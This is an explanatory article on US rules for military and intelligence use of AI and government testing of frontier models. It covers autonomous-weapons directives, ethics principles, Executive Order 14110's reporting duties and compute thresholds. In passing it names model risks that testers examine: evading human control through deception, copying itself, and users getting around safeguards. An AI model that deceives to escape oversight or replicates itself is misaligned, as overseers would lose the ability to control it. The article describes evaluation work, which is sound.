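# Government requirements for military and national security use of AI and testing of frontier models

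## The agencies, the legal instruments and the two kinds of requirement

Armed forces and intelligence services use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in drone footage, translate intercepted calls, search computer networks for weaknesses and draft staff papers. Engineers build some of this software specifically for weapons, but a growing share comes from the companies that sell chatbots to the public. Governments, especially the United States government, have responded with two kinds of requirement.

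One kind of requirement sets out what agencies may not do with AI, what they must check before they put a system into service, and who is accountable when it fails. The other kind concerns misuse by outsiders. Government specialists test a company's frontier model (a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time) to learn whether it would help someone break into a power company's network or make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

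Both kinds of requirement involve testing. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, with Department of War as its secondary name since September 2025) tests whether an AI system works reliably for its own troops before fielding it. A misuse test measures how well a model would work for an attacker, so a high score is bad, unlike in the Pentagon's reliability tests.

The two kinds of requirement also differ in their legal basis. A US intelligence agency has to follow the President's rules on AI because it belongs to the executive branch. Private companies don't have to follow those rules, and American companies have mostly let the government test their models by agreement. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes one such arrangement, in which Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),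 the Commerce Department's standards agency, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for publication of the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

US law defines AI broadly enough for both kinds of requirement. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* defines it as a machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". This covers both a missile's target-recognition software and a chatbot.

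### What binds whom

Five types of instrument carry most of the American requirements.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How it ends | Can an outsider enforce it in court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential memorandum | Executive-branch officials and agencies | The President, or a successor, revokes or replaces it | Usually not |
| Executive order | Mainly the same officials; private parties for the most part indirectly | As above; Congress can also nullify an order that rests on power it delegated | Usually not |
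| Pentagon directive | The department's military and civilian staff | The department reissues or cancels it, sometimes on the President's instruction | Usually not, though the law is less settled |
| Statute | Whomever Congress names | Congress passes a new statute, or a court strikes it down | Sometimes |
| Contract | The agency and the supplier | It expires, or the parties amend it, or one of them terminates it | Generally only the parties can |

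An executive order and a presidential memorandum have the same substantive legal effect, and both stay in force under a new President until that President acts, according to the Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order*. As Richards (2021) explained in *Executive Orders*, a primer for members of Congress, either one must draw its authority from Article II of the Constitution, which vests executive power in the President, or from a statute in which Congress delegated power.

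Publication is a more practical difference. The government must print executive orders of general legal effect in the Federal Register, its official gazette. A national security memorandum can stay secret, and many do for years or decades after the administration that issued them has left office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). Recent practice has been more open. President Trump had published all but one of the national security memoranda of his second term by October 2025, according to *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025), a running list kept by the privacy group EPIC. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which now governs AI in defence and intelligence, is also public, but in it the President called for a classified annex.

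A President can revoke a predecessor's executive orders and memoranda by signing a new one. Richards gave the example of an order about union notices in federal contracts: George H. W. Bush issued it in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009. AI policy has changed faster. President Biden's main executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Biden's separate memorandum on AI in national security, NSM-25, remained in effect for more than sixteen months after the change of government because nobody had rescinded it.

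Congress can make a policy harder to reverse by writing it into a statute, as it did with some sanctions on Russia that Presidents had first imposed by order. It can also refuse to fund an order or repeal it. Repeal is rare because Presidents can veto bills that would repeal their own orders; one study that Richards cited found that Congress had modified less than 4% of executive orders. Congress cannot override an order that rests on powers the Constitution gives to the President alone. How far that exception would protect a memorandum on military AI is debatable, because the Constitution divides the war powers between Congress and the President.

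Outsiders can do little through the courts to hold an agency to a President's instructions. NSPM-11 ends with a standard clause under which it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government or its officials. The June 2026 order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the same clause.

A lawsuit by Mark Moyar, a former official, shows the effect of such wording. He sued the Pentagon and the US Agency for International Development for the records behind decisions on his security clearance, relying on an executive order that entitles people to such records when an agency finds them unfit for access. In *Moyar v. United States Department of Defense* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, held that the order governed only the internal management of the executive branch and gave him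 no enforceable right. The usual routes for suing an agency did not help him because they allow people to enforce existing rights but do not create new ones. The judges considered the point settled enough to decide the case without a published opinion.

The same court was more careful about the Pentagon's own rules. A department manual says that people seeking clearances have a "right" to request the records, and the D.C. Circuit sent the case back because the lower court had not considered whether Moyar could sue on that basis, without ruling that he could. A directive on autonomous weapons is a weaker basis for a lawsuit than such a manual, because instructions on how officers should review a weapon do not obviously give any particular person a right.

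Plaintiffs also have to show an injury. When the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, challenged a 2020 executive order on online censorship, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in its *Memorandum Opinion* that the claimed injury was neither concrete nor imminent, because the order imposed no obligation on the group and only directed officials to take preliminary steps. A group challenging a memorandum on military AI would probably face the same problem. Secrecy would make an injury even harder to show, since people harmed by a classified system may never learn of it.

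Courts review what agencies do under an order and can set aside actions that conflict with a statute. A plaintiff may therefore be able to argue that an agency broke the law by following the President's instructions. An argument that the agency ignored those instructions will usually fail, so detecting noncompliance is left to superiors, inspectors general and congressional committees.

Rules for agencies reach companies mainly through contracts. A memorandum to cabinet secretaries does not bind a software firm, but it can determine what they require of the firm when they buy from it. In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, either "for default", meaning the supplier failed to perform, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment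 of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), told its clients to expect the memorandum's general principles to become contract requirements.

### Where the civilian rules stop

Which rules apply to a given use of AI depends largely on whether the AI forms part of a "national security system". Under the U.S. Code, this is an information system that an agency or its contractor uses or operates and that meets any one of six conditions. Five of them turn on the system's function:

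- intelligence activities;
- cryptologic activities (making and breaking codes) related to national security;
- command and control of military forces;
- equipment that is an integral part of a weapon;
- work critical to the direct fulfilment of a military or intelligence mission.

Under the sixth condition, a system also qualifies if procedures for classified information protect it at all times. Congress excluded routine business software, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management, from the mission-critical category only, so a payroll system that handles classified data under such procedures still qualifies.

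The definition applies to individual systems, so one agency can have both national security systems and ordinary ones. A Pentagon personnel office that uses a chatbot to sort job applications is doing ordinary administration, but the same chatbot becomes part of a national security system if analysts run it on a classified network to summarise intercepted messages. Civilian departments operate national security systems too, and deciding which systems qualify is evidently not always easy. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), on the cybersecurity of these systems, the President ordered a working group to resolve conflicts over which civilian-agency systems belong in the category.

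*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) is the main text for ordinary government use of AI. This memorandum, known as M-25-21, was issued by the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and operate. It requires minimum risk-management practices for "high-impact" AI, and agencies must stop using such a system if they cannot properly reduce its risks. It excludes AI used as a component of a national security system. A footnote refers readers to other policies for those systems, among them the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the intelligence agencies' ethical principles, but does not mention NSM-25, which was in force at the time.

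Public reporting of most uses stops at the same boundary. Agencies must list their AI uses in an annual inventory, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) excludes AI in national security systems and all AI used within the intelligence agencies, even for payroll.

Information-security law already had a similar division. Under the U.S. Code, most of OMB's and the Department of Homeland Security's powers over the security of federal computers do not extend to national security systems. The head of each agency that runs such a system is responsible for its security, under standards that the President directs.

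### The agencies

The Pentagon is the largest user of military AI and writes its own directives on weapons. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies and has a say in their budgets. Under the U.S. Code, the Director also has access to the national intelligence they collect, unless the President or the law provides otherwise.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Its director is also the "National Manager" for national security systems, and as such can issue emergency directives to other agencies about threats to those systems. The NSA's AI Security Center works with companies and other agencies to protect American AI from theft and attack. General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, included "evaluation methodology" among the center's tasks when he announced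 it in 2023, according to Breaking Defense.

The Committee on National Security Systems issues rules for the systems themselves. President Trump re-established it in NSPM-12 with four members: the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence, the director of OMB and the director of the NSA, each acting through a deputy or chief information officer. Agencies that own or operate national security systems must comply with its directives.

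The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is the civilian body that tests companies' models and the companies' main point of contact for that testing. For nuclear questions, the government turns to the Energy Department's weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia), whose staff design and maintain the country's warheads. The department owns these laboratories, but contractors run them, and the definition of "agency" in M-25-21 excludes contractor-operated laboratories engaged in national defence research. The memorandum may still apply to some of their work, because it covers AI used on behalf of a covered agency.

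### How a misuse test works

A company first gives testers access to the model, ideally in two versions, with and without the safeguards planned for public release. These safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and filters that block certain answers. Testers use the protected version to see how easily a determined user could get around the safeguards. They use the unprotected version to see what that user, or someone who stole the model, would gain. Testers who have only the protected version can learn little about the model's capabilities from a refusal.

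The evaluators then give the model a set of tasks. In a cyber test, they may give it control of software tools on an isolated network and have it look for a hidden string of text that it can reach only by breaking in, which makes scoring automatic. Biological and chemical tests rely more on written questions and on problems such as finding the fault in a failed laboratory procedure, and specialists often have to grade the answers. The results depend heavily on the set-up, because a model that fails on its first attempt may succeed on its tenth, or once it has a search engine. A hurried test therefore tends to understate the danger.

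The raw score then needs to be compared with other results. A score of 60% on a virology exam could be alarming or trivial, depending on how practising virologists and earlier models did on the same questions. Governments most want to know the uplift, meaning how much the model improves a person's ability to do harm compared with the tools that person already had. The most direct way to measure it is an experiment in which one group of volunteers works with the model and another with only the internet. Such trials are slow and expensive, and nobody can ethically run one to the point of a finished weapon. Time is also short, because the voluntary framework in the June 2026 order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer plans to pass it to other trusted partners. Most pre-release results therefore come from exams and simulated tasks, and estimating real-world harm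 from them requires judgement.

Finally, the testers write a report for the company and for other agencies, sometimes with a public summary. Under a voluntary agreement, the company decides how to respond to the report. Tests after release follow the same pattern, except that the government needs no special access to a model that anyone can download.

Test results about weapons often stay classified, and in the nuclear case the reason is partly legal. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A chatbot's correct answer to a design question may therefore be secret, and an expert who marks it as correct has confirmed it. Only people with the right clearances can set or grade such a test. For biological, chemical and cyber tests, the reasons are more practical. A full account of which questions drew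 useful answers would guide attackers, and the choice of questions can reveal what a government knows or fears. Secrecy also keeps developers from training a model on the test.

Outsiders cannot check the work, because in the June 2026 order the President made the cyber benchmark classified and left the director of the NSA to decide which models cross its threshold. The order does not define the threshold, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out to Congress.

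### Main instruments, 2012 to 2026

- November 2012: Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*
- February 2020: Department of Defense ethical principles for AI
- July 2020: Principles of AI Ethics for the Intelligence Community
- June 2022: Department of Defense Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway
- January 2023: revised Directive 3000.09
- 30 October 2023: Executive Order 14110
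- March 2024: OMB Memorandum M-24-10
- August 2024: testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI
- 24 October 2024: National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25)
- 20 January 2025: Executive Order 14148
- 23 January 2025: Executive Order 14179
- 3 April 2025: OMB Memorandum M-25-21
- 2 June 2026: Executive Order 14409
- 5 June 2026: National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11)
- 12 June 2026: National Security Presidential Memorandum 12 (NSPM-12)

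## 2012 to 2023: rules for autonomous weapons and the first ethical principles

The Pentagon issued its first rules on autonomous weapons in November 2012, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved a revision in January 2023. The core of the directive did not change, according to the department's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). In June 2026 the Trump administration gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite it again, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

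### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator watches and can stop, if they don't need the operator's input before they attack.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find and track possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer itself to the target. Some homing missiles that lock on after launch also qualify, if their crews follow procedures that make the seeker likely to detect only the selected targets.

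The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends largely on the phrase "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. An operator who sends a missile after one column of tanks is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, while an operator who sends it to find any tank of a certain model in a valley is using an autonomous one.

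The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, which matters in the dispute over targeting software.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Designers must build both kinds of weapon so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack, though news reports and even senior officers have interpreted the rule in these ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) told Congress that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. It also quoted a 2018 government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and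 even functions of one system. A commander can exercise this judgment well before the attack, by assessing the area and deciding to send the weapon there.

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, illustrated the point with the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly. If more missiles arrive than a person can track, the sailor switches it to an automatic mode in which it picks its own targets. Horowitz's second example was a hypothetical air-to-air missile that uses image recognition to find its target and that nobody can recall after launch. Horowitz considers it enough that, in both cases, a commander has authorised force and an operator has decided to use the weapon.

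Horowitz ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, so he was defending his own work, but the text supports him. It bans no type of weapon and does not mention a "human in the loop". Others object to these omissions. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. Forty-two states backed a stricter standard, "meaningful human control", in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army site. The United States opposes that phrase because, in Horowitz's account, it implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive.

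The word "appropriate" sets no fixed minimum, so the phrase alone cannot rule out any weapon. The practical limits come from the testing and from the officials who must approve the weapon.

### Testing

Every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon must be tested, including those that need no senior approval. Testers must examine hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, and look for unanticipated behaviour. They need enough evidence that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that if it can't, it will break off or request the operator's input. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms using new data. Changes after the first operational tests require more testing to make sure critical safety features still work.

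The directive sets no pass mark, such as a maximum rate of mistaken attacks. It aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which, according to its glossary, does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated, while the 2023 version requires them to provide "sufficient confidence". The newer standard better reflects what tests can prove and is easier to meet.

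### The senior review

Some autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in the first review and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in the second. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military planners supports them.

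Four categories are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

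The last three categories cover only weapons that target materiel (equipment), so a defensive gun that selects people as targets would need the full review.

The third category was new in 2023. The revision also dropped a 2012 requirement that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be designed not to pick new targets after losing their radio link. A weapon designed to do so would now presumably count as having an autonomous mode, and so need senior approval.

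In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review at the request of any of the four officials who conduct it. The 2023 version dropped a 2012 rule that the legal review could not be waived, but a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to have lawyers review every such weapon they buy or modify. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report waivers. According to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the department has 30 days to explain the reason for a waiver, the weapon involved and the expected duration.

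### A loitering munition under review

A loitering munition is a small uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area and dives onto a target. Suppose the Army wants one that searches a ten-kilometre square for up to 40 minutes, looks for one model of enemy air-defence vehicle and attacks without human approval.

The munition counts as autonomous because the operator chooses a model of vehicle and an area, not a specific target group. If the operator had to pick each vehicle from a video feed, the munition would be semi-autonomous and exempt from the review. A version that offered both modes would need the review. The other exemptions don't apply, because the munition is lethal and searches for targets instead of defending something. It would still need the review if an operator could call off the attack.

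The Army can build and test prototypes before any review, since the directive does not restrict research or experiments. Before formal development starts, the Army sends its request to the Under Secretary for Policy. Formal development starts at an acquisition decision called Milestone B for major programmes and after the preliminary design review for others.

In the first review, the three officials must verify seven things about the design and the plans. The Army would need to show how the munition stays inside its square and its 40 minutes, and what it does if jamming cuts it off. It would also have to account for risks to anything other than the target, such as a similarly shaped civilian lorry parked nearby. The officials also check for protection against failure and tampering, a credible test plan, a preliminary legal review, and plans to comply with the Pentagon's AI ethics principles.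 Finally, the design must allow for human judgment, which here means that a commander knows enough about the munition and the area to decide whether to launch it.

The Army then builds and tests the weapon, presumably against decoys, camouflage and civilian traffic. In the second review, the officials look for results instead of plans. They check that trained soldiers understand the controls and the weapon's limits, that engineers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly, that somebody is monitoring for changes in the environment or the data, and that the final legal review is complete. If they refuse approval, the Army cannot field the weapon.

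Approval covers the use the officials examined. If the Army later wanted to use the munition against infantry or in a city, the change in targets or surroundings would probably be substantial enough to require both reviews again. A small software update would need testing but not new approval. Commanders would remain responsible for each launch under the law of war and the rules of engagement.

Horowitz describes the review as a simple checklist of rules that already applied to every weapon. That is largely right on paper, though the review mainly adds the power for three named officials to refuse approval. Whether they have ever done so is not public. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon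 reviews* (2023). Perhaps no such weapon had reached formal development, or programmes had kept to the exempt categories. Horowitz suggests another reason, which is that many people inside the Pentagon believed autonomous weapons were prohibited. After the 2023 revision, officials declined to discuss any particular weapon, though one told DefenseScoop that the process had started and that the details were classified.

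### The ethical principles of 2020

The AI principles that the reviewers apply date from February 2020. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had spent 15 months on them, and they cover both combat and office uses of AI. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* lists them under five words:

- Responsible: staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for the AI.
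- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand how the technology works, and can audit its methods and data sources.
- Reliable: each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: engineers build systems so that staff can detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves.

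The Secretary of Defense adopted the principles by memorandum, which made them department policy. However, they contain no thresholds or penalties, and much of their wording is vague enough that people could disagree about whether a project complies. The 2023 directive gave them more force for weapons by requiring the three officials to verify compliance before they approve a weapon that uses AI. The principles still fit some weapons poorly, since it is hard to see how anyone could switch off Horowitz's imagined missile after launch.

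The intelligence agencies followed in July 2020 with six principles, which the Director of National Intelligence approved, according to ODNI's *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020). The principles for staff are to respect the law and human dignity, be transparent and accountable, counter bias, apply human judgment, make systems secure, and draw on outside science. Under the principles, human judgment matters most when an action could deprive someone of constitutional rights or interfere with civil liberties.

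The Intelligence Community's principles required even less of agencies. The Intelligence Community described them as general norms for applying existing rules and stated that they "do not modify or supersede applicable laws, executive orders, or policies." It promised transparency only as far as security allowed. An analyst who used AI to search intercepted messages had to obey the same surveillance law as before, with no new prohibitions.

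### Human control of nuclear launch

The Pentagon avoids "loop" language except when discussing nuclear weapons. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The October 2024 rules under NSM-25 repeated this commitment in their list of prohibited uses.

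President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement that did not define control or provide a way to check that either side complied.

A month later, Congress made it US policy, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a President's decision on nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The policy carries no penalties, but a President cannot rescind it the way President Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026.

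The Lima statement covers the decision, and the statute covers human action in carrying it out. Only the posture review clearly covers the information a President receives beforehand. None of the three completely bars AI from early-warning systems. A President with minutes to decide could rely on a warning that software had filtered and an officer had only briefly checked, and the government could still say that humans were in control.

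### The dispute over definitions

The 2026 rewrite reopened the question of what an autonomous weapon is. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argue for a broader definition. They write that officials still picture a drone or a missile, while the important choices are moving into software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike. They want the definition to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without a human operator, whether it is inside a munition or commands one. They want to speed up the adoption of autonomy and see a clearer definition as part of that.

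Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours an update instead, but agrees that people cannot settle on what "autonomous weapons" means. The 2023 text offers some support for a modest change. Its definition already depends on what a system does, and its glossary defines an operator as "a person". If a program assigns ten drones to ten targets and no person chooses any of the targets, no operator has selected them, so the drones and program together arguably already form an autonomous weapon. However, a programme office could use the exclusion for systems that are not weapon systems to keep the software out of the review. Adding a sentence to close that gap would achieve much of what Bondar and Mande want.

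Their own proposal goes further and covers any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Read literally, that could include programs that summarise intelligence reports or plan supply routes, and three senior officials could not usefully review all of them.

The meaning of "select" is also unclear. In 2012 the Pentagon defined target selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged. In 2023 it changed this to the "identification" of a target for engagement, which sounds more like recognising an object than deciding to attack it. Software that highlights vehicles on a screen identifies targets in the everyday sense, but the directive classes it as semi-autonomous as long as a person chooses the target. Negotiators at the United Nations have separated identifying from selecting. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) quotes their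 June 2026 draft, which describes a weapon combined with "functionally integrated technological components that can identify, select, and engage a target". That wording would also make it harder to exclude software that runs on a separate computer from the weapon.

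## 2023 to 2024: companies' reports to government and the first tests before release

In early 2023 no federal agency could demand test results from a company training a chatbot the way the Pentagon can from a missile contractor, even if officials feared that the chatbot would help someone make a nerve agent. President Biden tried to change that on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department. About a year later, the government began testing new models under formal, voluntary agreements.

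### What developers had to report

In section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or had shown that they intended to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". Such a model learns from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and works across many subjects. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's three examples are making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception.

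Safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition. A model that could explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen still counted even if its developer had trained it to refuse such requests.

To bind private companies, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets Presidents put defence orders ahead of civilian ones and gather information about industry. The order described the reports as a way to verify the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence. That wording tied the reports to supply, the Act's main concern. Whether the armed forces can count on working AI is clearly a question about supply. But a company might have argued in court that Congress never meant the Act to cover whether a chatbot teaches virology, which has a less obvious link to supply.

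The reports covered three subjects:

- current and planned training of such models, and how the company protected that work from sophisticated intruders;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model fail or do harm, and what the company did in response.

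NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidance on red-teaming. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 did not require them to run such tests. A developer that had never examined its model for biological risk could apparently say so and still comply. The Commerce Department gained no power to delay or forbid a model, so developers did not have to wait for its response before release.

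The department had until 28 January 2024 to put the duty in place. In September 2024 it proposed a rule for quarterly reports, but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The filings are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many models the companies reported or whether any official acted on a report.

Owners of very large computing clusters had a separate duty to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Under the interim threshold, this applied to clusters in a single data centre with fast connections between the machines and a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at the threshold would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed. Real training runs use perhaps 40% of the theoretical maximum, so they would take about a month. A company that split the same machines between two sites might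 have avoided this duty, but not the duty to report the model itself.

Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose regulations under which US cloud companies would report any foreign customer that used their computers to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to pass on the same information and verify their customers' identities. For these rules, Biden relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015.

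### The arithmetic of the thresholds

The order left the Commerce Department to decide which models were large enough to report. Until it did, companies had to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. An operation is a single calculation on two numbers, such as an addition or multiplication.

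Engineers estimate the total for a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was one of the most capable models that anyone could download that year, but it fell below the threshold for reporting. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 38% of the threshold. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach it.

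Governments could still test the model, and between October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran three public benchmarks on it, according to NIST. The benchmarks covered school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in fourteen languages. The institutes acknowledged that the first two were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones. They ran the tests to practise working together, and the results gave no information about weapons.

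The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower because such models are usually much smaller, and the danger comes more from what they learn than from their size. A biological model with 20 billion parameters would pass 10²³ operations after training on about 830 billion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters would pass it after 2.4 trillion tokens, but would have fewer than the "tens of billions" of parameters in the definition of a dual-use foundation model. It was unclear whether its developer had to report. The Commerce Department could have insisted on a report because the interim rule applied to "any model" above the threshold, but the developer could have cited the definition in response.

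Counting operations is practical because a company can estimate the total before training begins, using the number of chips and the length of the run. Tests of what a model can do have to wait until the model exists, and by then a thief could have taken it. The weakness of the count is that it measures the computation used to train a model, while officials care about what the model can do.

### The 10²⁶ line three years later

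That weakness has grown as developers have learned to get more from each operation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, published data on the training of the company's models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If Biden's order and its interim threshold had still been in force, Anthropic would not have had to report most of its 2026 models, though they are far more capable than any model that existed when he signed the order.

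According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification on social media, Kaplan's figure also covers the later stages of training, in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. The pseudonymous author called this "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" allows for the possibility that the largest Claude models exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guessed that recent improvements in method let a developer match an earlier model with about a third of the computing power. If so, a model that once took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train would now take about 10²⁶, and a developer could stay just under the threshold without losing capability.

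Training after the first stage makes the count of computing power harder to interpret. According to Radar Digital, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Most of that difference presumably came from later training. The order's limit applied to the computing power used to train a model and didn't distinguish between stages, so the total should have included later training too.

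Lowering the threshold also creates problems. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations could burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks put leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times higher. Four days later, Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were at less than a tenth of Sacks's figure. But Sacks had a point about the proposed threshold, since it would have covered Llama 3.1 405B, which is now more than two years old and well behind the best models.

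Biden's order told the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly. Even updated thresholds would not have reliably identified dangerous models, because at any given time an efficient developer can build a more dangerous model than a wasteful one with the same number of operations. Officials can still use a threshold to find large projects early, but they need tests to learn which finished models are dangerous.

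### Section 4.4: weapons and made-to-order DNA

Section 4.4 of Biden's order covered CBRN weapons, particularly biological ones. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess how people could misuse AI to make such weapons and how AI could help counter them. The department had to consult the Energy Department, AI companies, academics and outside testers, then report to the President on which types of model posed a risk and how the government should regulate or oversee them.

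The department completed its report in April 2024 and published it that June. It warned that AI could lower the barriers to a CBRN attack for people at every level of skill. It also found gaps in existing American rules on biological and chemical security, which, combined with wider use of AI, could make both deliberate and accidental harm from research more likely. Its recommendations were not binding on companies and relied heavily on government, developers and scientists cooperating to share what they know and agree on guidance for testing and releasing risky models. The finding about gaps in existing rules is more useful, since the government can tighten the rules for laboratories and their suppliers without first determining how dangerous a particular chatbot is.

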